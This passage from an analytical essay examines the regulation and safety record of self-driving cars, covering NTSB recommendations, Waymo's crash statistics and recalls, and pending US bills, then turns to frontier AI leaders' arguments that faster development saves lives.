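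In letters dated December 11, the NTSB (2019) sent five recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state officials. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory (H-19-47) and to evaluate them, including how companies monitored their safety drivers (H-19-48). It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattention (H-19-49), and to have a group of experts review each application before granting a permit (H-19-50). It asked AAMVA to tell the states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to require the same application and review (H-19-51).

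The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. The self-assessments were still voluntary in August 2020, when Uber updated its own, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020). In 2021 Arizona's legislature turned much of the 2018 order into law, by votes of 59 to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2813*). ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* tells companies to follow existing laws and policies but doesn't mention a risk plan or an expert review. The association could satisfy the NTSB's recommendation by writing to its members, and it is unclear whether any state tightened its rules as a result.

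These reviews would not necessarily have delayed the mass use of self-driving cars, because companies can keep working on tracks and in simulation while officials read a safety plan. Uber's public testing stopped for nine months after the crash that a better plan might have prevented. Someone who accepts the lives-saved argument could still strongly object to a rule that did postpone mass use. If mature self-driving cars would save 16,000 Americans a year, a one-month delay would lead to about 1,300 extra deaths.

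### The rules in 2026

NHTSA now collects far more information than it did in 2018. Its standing order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports help regulators find faults after a crash, but the NTSB wanted regulators to examine a company's precautions before it started testing.

NHTSA is also preparing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define the skills a car must have and the tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive, and may drop the mirror requirement too. Removing such rules probably does little harm, since a computer doesn't need mirrors to drive,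 but writing rules for the software is harder.

Congress has been trying to pass a law on self-driving vehicles since 2017. The most advanced bill in mid-2026, the BUILD America 250 Act, covered only trucks and buses. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, the full House had not yet voted. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a person on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children.

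A mandatory safety case is close to what the NTSB asked for in 2019, though for different vehicles. The safety threshold is lower than the "two times better" that Mark Rosekind wanted when he ran NHTSA in 2016. Manufacturers would also have to rely mostly on engineering evidence, because deaths are too rare for a test fleet to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

For cars, the main bill is the SELF DRIVE Act, whose full name begins "Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment." The House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade (2026) took it up on February 10 and advanced it by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), though she expected the parties to agree eventually. They had not agreed by June.

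The dispute is largely about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Businesses want one set of rules, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) warned of a "patchwork" of state regulations. States have kept adding rules. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Texas introduced safety rules in 2026 after Waymo's cars tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and drove into floodwater. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure. If Congress overrode the states before NHTSA finished its own requirements, there could be years in which neither level of government controlled how the cars drove.

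### One death toll, three uses

Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act use the lives-saved argument much as Rosekind did, though more carefully. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, calling the cars "a tool to save lives by reducing human error." He blamed human error for most crashes rather than for 94 percent of them, but like Rosekind he reasoned from human error to saved lives.

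Opponents cite the death toll too. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told the subcommittee in January that the United States lagged far behind other developed countries on road deaths. It gave this as a reason to keep state and local protections, and called some of the proposals "anti-consumer gifts to industry." The comparison doesn't rule out that self-driving cars would help.

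In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a House subcommittee that average drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A computer has to be very good to beat that average, even though it includes drunk drivers, people not wearing seat belts and old cars without modern safety features. He said that automatic emergency braking had been shown to save lives but automated steering had not. He also wanted more done about drunk driving, road design and public transport.

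He urged Congress not to let "a manufactured urgency" push it into passing laws that favoured the industry. He argued mainly that companies under pressure from investors and competitors would cut corners if the law let them, so without a safety requirement the public would get the least safety the industry thought it could deliver. He also did not think rules were holding companies back, since they could already choose a state with favourable laws. Uber, for example, moved to Arizona.

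Koopman proposed that Congress make companies follow the safety standards their own industry had written, an idea the Department of Transportation had suggested in 2020. He wanted them to report traffic violations, hard braking and any stop that blocked a lane for more than a minute, which would be harder to manipulate than disengagements. He argued that until federal rules were ready, states should keep their powers, and the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one.

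Some of his testimony is out of date. He thought the technology might need 5 to 25 more years to mature, and there was no independently checked evidence then that it improved safety. Waymo has since grown into a large commercial service. But his case for requiring safety doesn't depend on the cars being unsafe. If they are as safe as their makers say, following the industry's own standards should be a small burden.

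### "Beating China"

The title of the hearing at which Koopman testified listed "Beating China" after safety and mobility. Competition with China is a separate reason to move quickly, and a politician can accept it without believing that the cars will save lives. It can't explain the rules in force when Herzberg died, because Ducey was competing with California and federal officials introduced their 2016 policy by citing road deaths.

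Koopman answered the point about China by saying that companies in China, Europe and the United States already had prototypes on the road, so the race to put robotaxis there was over. The race that mattered, he said, was to make them safe and reliable at scale. He predicted that foreign companies, facing stricter regulators at home, would get ahead on safety engineering while using America as a lightly regulated place to test. He offered little evidence for this, but the prediction challenges the assumption that weaker rules help American companies win.

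The BUILD America bill also reflects rivalry with foreign suppliers. It would bar the Department of Transportation and anyone receiving federal funds from buying lidar, the laser sensors many self-driving vehicles use, from "countries of concern," a restriction unrelated to how well a truck drives.

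## Has Waymo's safety record proved the argument right?

In 2023, Koopman told Congress that nobody had independently shown self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and an outside study has since found a large reduction too.

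For city streets, Waymo's safety record is good evidence that machines can be safer than people, which was only a forecast when Uber and Tesla relied on it. It is weaker evidence that companies should have hurried, because Waymo moved more slowly than Uber or Cruise.

### The figures

Waymo publishes its results with a list of the crashes they are based on, taken from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts every crash, whoever caused it. The table compares Waymo's record over 271.3 million miles with the record expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

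| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

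Gaps this large are not due to chance. Waymo's cars injure far fewer passengers and, as the pedestrian row shows, far fewer pedestrians, which counts against the worry that robotaxis might protect passengers at pedestrians' expense.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo's method avoids most of the faults in Tesla's and Cruise's comparisons. The company starts with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where its cars run, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. If they do a third of their miles downtown, the downtown rate gets a third of the weight in the baseline.

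It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company usually has data only on its own car in a collision, so comparing its crash rate with the total number of crashes per mile would make an average fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. The airbag and serious injury figures include no such correction.

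The baseline covers all drivers in those counties, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. That is reasonable if robotaxis replace average drivers, but they may mostly replace taxi and ride-hail drivers, for whom Waymo says no suitable public crash data exist. The age of the cars explains little of the gap. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles found 90 percent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers of vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

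A harder problem is that many of Waymo's cars are empty. Zipper (2026) reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Bloomberg CityLab) that about half of Waymo's miles in California involve no passengers. Koopman told him he would expect a robotaxi to do a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi, because it carries an average of 0.5 people and the taxi carries 1.5. But empty seats can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, or in airbag deployments, since a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

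Empty miles reduce the safety benefit per trip. If Waymo's cars are empty for half their miles, they drive two miles for every mile a passenger travels. That is 1.34 injury crashes per million miles of passenger travel, compared with 3.77 for people driving themselves, a reduction of 64 percent instead of 82.

### Mixed software and remote helpers

Waymo keeps changing its software, and its safety record combines all the versions. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's self-driving research centre, questioned whether it was fair to compare this mixture with human drivers. Koopman wanted companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Bryan Reimer of MIT raised the same problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

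Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions. Its successive reports partly support this. Waymo (2026) found 82 percent fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82 percent at 271 million, so the cars must have done about as well over the latest 100 million miles as before. This answers the worry that the older software's good record is hiding worse results from newer software. It does not rule out a faulty update in the future, which is Koopman's main concern.

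Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, objected that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing this "human babysitting." The crash figures cover the whole service, including the remote staff, and that combined record is what matters to a pedestrian. But they don't show how safe the cars would be if Waymo's fleet grew faster than its remote staff.

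On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Waymos stopped in the road and blocked intersections, but none crashed.

### Who has checked the results

Several of the studies behind Waymo's figures have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. John Scanlon and colleagues published the human baseline in 2024. That year, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles with it and found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes and a 55 percent lower rate of police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In 2025, they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and broke it down by crash type. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working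 with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 3.8 million miles, they found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote all of these papers. Reviewers can check a paper's method without auditing the company's data. Liu told Zipper that he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo responded that it publishes its crash and location data.

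An outside analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), later counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own result. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the study covered 50 million driverless miles, and results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

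The IIHS result for San Francisco is far weaker than the 90 percent drop in injury crashes that Waymo reports there. The two figures measure different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the IIHS figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. The whole sample included only 64 Waymo crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the human crash rate there would have been about 200, so the overall finding holds even if the city figures are imprecise.

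In 2020, the IIHS estimated that self-driving cars would prevent one-third of crashes if they took the same risks as people. Waymo's cars have done much better than that, probably because Waymo designed them to follow speed limits and drive cautiously.

### Too few miles to count deaths

The lives-saved argument is about deaths, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because its cars haven't driven enough miles to estimate one reliably. Crashes involving its driverless cars have killed two people. Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes both and says the Waymo was not at fault in either. In San Francisco, a driver going about 98 mph set off a seven-car pile-up that killed someone in another vehicle and hit an empty Waymo. In the other crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then struck and killed the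 rider.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by its deaths for Zipper's article. At 127 million miles and two deaths, the result was one death per 63.5 million miles, worse than the national average of about one per 80 million. At 220 million miles, still with two deaths, the same calculation gave one per 110 million, better than average. At the national average rate, about 1.6 deaths would be expected over 127 million miles and about 2.8 over 220 million, so two deaths is unremarkable in either case.

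Raifman's calculation is also somewhat unfair to Waymo because it counts a death in a seven-car crash against Waymo's miles alone, whereas the national rate divides all deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles.

Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND's simplest test requires, but that test allows no deaths. With two deaths, the same method requires about 578 million miles. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about eight more years at the 4 million miles a week it reported in March 2026.

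It would still be surprising if a fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes killed people as often as human drivers do. Liu thought robotaxi crashes might be deadlier if passengers skipped their seat belts, though Waymo requires them to buckle up. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, but the results are consistent with the injury figures. Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers on city streets, though nobody has shown this directly.

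Even a perfect record would have saved only about three lives so far, because that is how many people human drivers would have killed over Waymo's 271 million miles at the national rate. The argument that self-driving cars would save thousands of lives still depends on future growth.

### How Google got there

Google began the program in 2009 and at first considered a driver assistance feature for highways. Around 2013 it let employees try one, and cameras recorded them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the results had been frightening and that people who had lost track of the road found it hard to take over. Google dropped the feature and decided to build only cars that would need no human driver.

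Tesla began selling the same kind of feature in 2015. Google's decision may have led to some deaths if driver assistance saves lives in ordinary use, but Tesla's published figures can't establish that it does.

The decision did not free Google from automation complacency, because its test cars still needed safety drivers. In June 2018, three months after Uber's crash in Tempe, a Waymo safety driver working alone fell asleep on a freeway in Mountain View. The driver's foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the software, and the car hit the median, as The Information reported that October. Waymo, too, sometimes relied on one person per car, so its practice differed less from Uber's than its reputation suggests.

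Waymo removed drivers more gradually. In late 2017, it began running some cars around Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. In October 2018, it received California's first permit for driverless testing. It limited those cars to Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, an area it said it knew well, according to Hawkins (2018), and promised to notify new communities before expanding. Waymo started charging passengers near Phoenix that December, with safety drivers in the cars, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. It did not offer public freeway rides in California until November 2025.

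California's permits follow similar stages: testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to a California Assembly analysis, 36 companies hold permits for the first stage and only six have received one for the second. Waymo therefore had to go through these stages in California, but the rules set no minimum time for them. It took Waymo eleven years to get from its first car to a public driverless service.

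### Slotkin's case for speed

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, strengthened the lives-saved argument in a New York Times essay in December 2025. He cited data from nearly 100 million driverless miles, over which Waymo had 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025).

Slotkin compared the cars to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. He concluded that there was "a public health imperative" to expand self-driving cars quickly, in a passage that Schneier reprinted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Slotkin's argument is better than the one Uber and Cruise made because it starts from results instead of a forecast.

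The comparison to a drug trial stopped early has limits. Doctors who stop a trial then give patients the same drug they tested, but Waymo changes its product every few months. Its results also apply to mild weather and mostly slow streets. Because they come from one company, they support letting Waymo expand on similar streets but give no reason to trust Tesla's robotaxis or Amazon's Zoox. Slotkin accepts this last point, writing in a later Noema essay that only Waymo publishes enough detail to judge.

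Schneier, a security technologist, set Slotkin's essay beside an argument from a co-author of a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence*, who also compared self-driving cars to a drug trial. The co-author thought regulators would have halted any trial that led to as many deaths as self-driving cars had. Several of Schneier's readers spotted the mistake. Patients die in many trials, and researchers stop a trial when more patients die with the treatment than without it. By that test, nothing in Waymo's surface-street record would justify stopping.

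Slotkin's Noema essay is mostly about why good safety figures haven't persuaded people. He argues that drivers overrate themselves and so hold machines to an impossible standard, and that this double standard "allows people to die" by slowing adoption. He doesn't estimate how much it has slowed adoption. Waymo added about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, so public distrust hasn't stopped it.

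He also admits that one ride made him wonder whether he had been too certain. A month after the Times essay, he was alone in a Waymo in San Francisco when it stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there through a green light.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drove. His main proposal, which many critics share, is therefore that the government should require every operator to publish crash rates by location and should check those rates against police and insurance records.

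### Would more robotaxis mean fewer deaths?

Zipper accepts that self-driving cars may turn out safer per trip but warns, as Koopman does, that people may travel so much more that deaths don't fall.

Waymo's figures make this objection much weaker for Waymo. The company answers that travel would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel an 80 percent reduction in crashes, but this understates its case. At a fifth of the crash rate, cars could drive five times as far, a 400 percent increase, before total crashes rose. Zipper's objection still applies to less safe competitors and to passengers who switch from trains and buses.

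Like Bailey and Erickson, Zipper argues that governments already have proven ways to cut road deaths, which he thinks would be quicker and cheaper. He worries that politicians will put off the unpopular ones, such as taking lanes away from cars, because they expect self-driving cars to solve the problem. Waymo replies that private money pays for its cars, so a city can support them and still rebuild its streets. That is a good answer about budgets, but it doesn't address Zipper's worry about politicians. However, he gives no example of a city that put off a safer street while it waited for robotaxis.

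### Freeways, floods and school buses

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026. On April 20, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing six events from that month in which cars had failed to recognise closures, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May after more cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled all 3,871 robotaxis running the affected software version. According to the recall notice, the software had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards."

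Waymo began restoring the rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order stands until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

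According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the June recall was Waymo's sixth. One in December 2025 addressed cars that drove past stopped school buses. Another, in May, came after an empty car slowed down for a flooded road but kept going. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Zipper also cites a Waymo that drove through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn.

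Waymo says the November freeway incidents involved no crashes or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its crash figures even if those figures covered freeways. A car may drive at speed into closed lanes many times before it kills a road worker. Average crash rates are slow to reveal dangers like this, as they were at Cruise.

Waymo handled the November order more carefully than Cruise handled its crash. It stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, although only California had required it to, and resumed freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. But Waymo, which others hold up as the model of caution, had already tried to fix the same fault once and misjudged its readiness, putting the cars back on the road before the fix was good enough. Freeway rides were the part of its service that it had expanded most recently.

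### Would moving faster have saved lives?

If Waymo had reached every stage a year earlier with equally good software, it would have driven about 200 million more miles by now, at 4 million miles a week. By Waymo's own figures, that would have prevented roughly 620 injury crashes and 40 that caused serious injury or death. At the national death rate, it would have saved at most about two lives. The benefit would grow to thousands of lives a year if the cars ever did a large share of American driving.

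The calculation depends on the assumption of "equally good software." Waymo released its cars only after deciding they were ready, so its record can't show what would have happened if it had released them sooner. Its freeway service offers limited evidence, since Waymo opened it and then had to close it twice in a year. Each closure also delayed any benefit the rides would have brought.

The opposite reading is that caution produced the benefit. Waymo gave up driver assistance, rejected Levandowski's advice to do without redundant brakes, and removed safety drivers one area at a time. Uber and Cruise moved faster, and neither runs a robotaxi program today. Cruise, the closer comparison, had driven more than five million driverless miles by October 2023, not far behind Waymo's total, but lost its permit within weeks. As a result, Cruise contributed almost nothing to the number of lives saved.

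This reading has gaps too. Cruise lost its permit partly because its staff had not told the state about the dragging, and a slower company could have made the same mistake. No one knows which of Waymo's precautions mattered. Computer vision also improved greatly while Waymo was testing, and a less patient company that had survived until 2024 might have benefited just as much.

Waymo also started years before Uber and Cruise, and had Google's money behind it. Money alone doesn't explain the outcome, since General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise. But Google could wait a decade for a product because it didn't need one to rescue the company, while the leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared from quarter to quarter that it would be closed. What looks like better judgment at Waymo may partly be the result of having more time than its rivals.

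Separating the effect of Waymo's caution from that of Google's resources would require comparing Waymo with a company that has similar resources but Uber's willingness to take risks. Tesla comes closest, and its robotaxis have begun running without safety monitors. But no federal rule requires Tesla to report its mileage by location, so there may never be usable data for the comparison that might settle the question.

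## Which benefits do frontier AI companies cite for moving fast?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, promise to save far more people than self-driving cars could. Their leaders talk most about curing disease, and then about abundance, meaning cheap energy, goods and expert help. Marc Andreessen, an investor, has argued most bluntly that moving fast is a duty. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has published the most detailed forecast of the benefits, spent the autumn of 2026 asking the industry to slow down.

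### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that "powerful AI" could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

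Amodei, a former biologist, estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei concluded that biology is short of talent, and that AI systems working as researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster.

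Amodei did not predict a hundredfold increase, because cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He thought clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved the mRNA versions in nine months, though Amodei thought it arguably should have taken about two. This is the closest he came in the essay to arguing that delay costs lives, and he was criticising drug approval, not safety tests for AI.

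He thought cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95 percent or more. He also thought doctors would probably learn to prevent Alzheimer's but might struggle to reverse existing damage. He warned that his list of forecasts would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details."

Amodei's cancer forecast allows a rough estimate of how many deaths a delay would cause, though he didn't make one himself. Cancer killed about 9.7 million people in 2022, according to the International Agency for Research on Cancer. If AI eventually prevented 95 percent of those deaths, and slowing AI by a year postponed every cure by a year, the delay would lead to about 9.2 million extra deaths (9.7 million × 0.95). The actual number of extra cancer deaths would probably be lower, because scientists could use existing models in the meantime and spend the year collecting data that the cures would need anyway. Delayed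 cures for other diseases would add to the total.

He did not use these benefits to argue for speed. He usually talked about the risks instead, because he expected market forces to produce many of the benefits regardless. He thought people could greatly change the risks, which is a reason to put extra effort into safety.

### Cures in interviews and investor videos

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used cures to argue for building more data centres. In his September 2025 blog post, "Abundant Intelligence," he wrote that "maybe" 10 gigawatts of computing power would let AI either find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that without enough computing power people would have to choose. OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had just announced a project of that size. The Independent covered the post under the headline *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer*, though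 Altman gave no date.

Altman has since sounded more confident, at least in the title of a 2026 CNN interview, *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035*. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s in *Built for broad benefit*. They acknowledged that electricity did not transform every household overnight and that its benefits spread unevenly, which suggests that when an invention helps people depends only partly on when it is invented. The OpenAI Foundation has also planned more than $100 million in grants for Alzheimer's research at six institutions, partly to generate new data, which a smarter model can't do by itself.

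Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a *60 Minutes* interview in April 2025 that curing all disease was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Cure all disease*, called the goal both outlandish and exactly right. Hassabis has better evidence than most for AI's value to medicine in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is a specialised system that DeepMind built years before it released a chatbot, so its success is weak support for hurrying general-purpose models to the public.

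Amodei made a bolder claim in November 2026, predicting that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*). He said this in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). The dates roughly match his 2024 essay if powerful AI has arrived about when he thought it might. But "relics of the past" omits his caveats about stubborn cancers and irreversible brain damage, which a company selling shares has a reason to leave out. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reported doubts about whether such predictions were realistic.

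In the same clip, Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" would earn society's trust to build the benefits. So he presented the cures as a reason to be careful, even when speaking to investors.

### "A form of murder"

Andreessen invests in AI companies through Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that could have saved them was stopped from existing. He listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI can fix. The statements above by Amodei, Altman and Hassabis are less extreme.

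Andreessen did not estimate the number of deaths, and he considered only those caused by delay. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, slowing its release to add safeguards would save lives, and by his reasoning the person who released it without them would be the murderer. His claim that *any* slowing causes deaths also covers a week spent testing a model that turns out to be dangerous. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and a regulator who delays a product for fear that it will hurt people has no such intention.

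Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but in *My techno-optimism* (2023) he objected that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He argued that some technologies improve the world more reliably than others and that some can limit the harm others do, and he doubted that companies seeking profit would automatically choose the right ones. On this view, a government could hold back dangerous models while speeding up medical ones.

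Andreessen would probably answer that governments can't tell which is which. He wrote in the manifesto that the people closest to buyers have the useful information and that central planners know nothing. This is a serious objection to officials picking future technologies, but a weaker one to testing whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack.

Critics see a financial motive in the claim that AI companies have a duty to move fast. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, described a belief that superintelligent AI will solve all of humanity's problems, so that building it as fast as possible is a moral imperative, "not to mention the investment opportunity of a lifetime." Maréchal linked this belief to the pitch that Elon Musk's SpaceX made to investors before its June 2026 stock market listing. The summary is hostile, and the people who make the pitch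 may still believe what they say.

### The lead over rivals and over China

Company leaders often combine the promise of cures with two other arguments. Amodei (2026) used both that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

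Amodei also explained why a company worried about AI should build it. In his "Race to the Top," Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. This works best if Anthropic leads, because a leader has more influence, but Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

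The arguments call for different kinds of speed. If cures are the reason to hurry, when somebody builds powerful AI matters much more than who does. The argument about careful companies requires Anthropic to stay near the front, but the front could move slowly. The argument about China concerns who builds powerful AI first. If the United States and China both slowed down by a year, and each could check that the other had, China would gain no lead and Anthropic could keep its place, but patients would wait longer for cures.

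Someone who wants to move fast because of China should welcome a slowdown that China also observes, and should oppose one only if China would cheat or refuse. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. But by September he was proposing that democratic governments try to coordinate with those countries while keeping export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Export controls can also protect an American lead without anyone in America moving faster.

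A different weakness of the argument about careful companies is that several rivals can make it at once, and each then speeds up the others. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race.

### Releasing models in order to learn

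OpenAI gives another reason for releasing models early. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, improves the safeguards, and then releases a more capable one. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that society would adapt better to a gradual arrival of AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, than to a sudden one. People would have time to try the systems, and governments to regulate them, while the stakes were still fairly low. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of release, including an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

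This safety argument gives a reason to release models in small steps. It includes no count of lives lost to delay, and it doesn't establish how long a company should test each model before release.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner criticised the release of ChatGPT in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They thought the release had apparently spurred "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies, the kind of race Altman had warned about. They contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Its leaders already believed in AI's benefits, but the company began releasing Claude only once publicly available models had nearly caught up, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).

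Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, raised a different objection in March 2025. OpenAI had just described its slow release of GPT-2, a 2019 model, as too cautious. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that it was an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He worried that the company now expected people with concerns to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would otherwise keep shipping. That standard puts the burden of proof on people who urge caution, as the lives-saved argument does.

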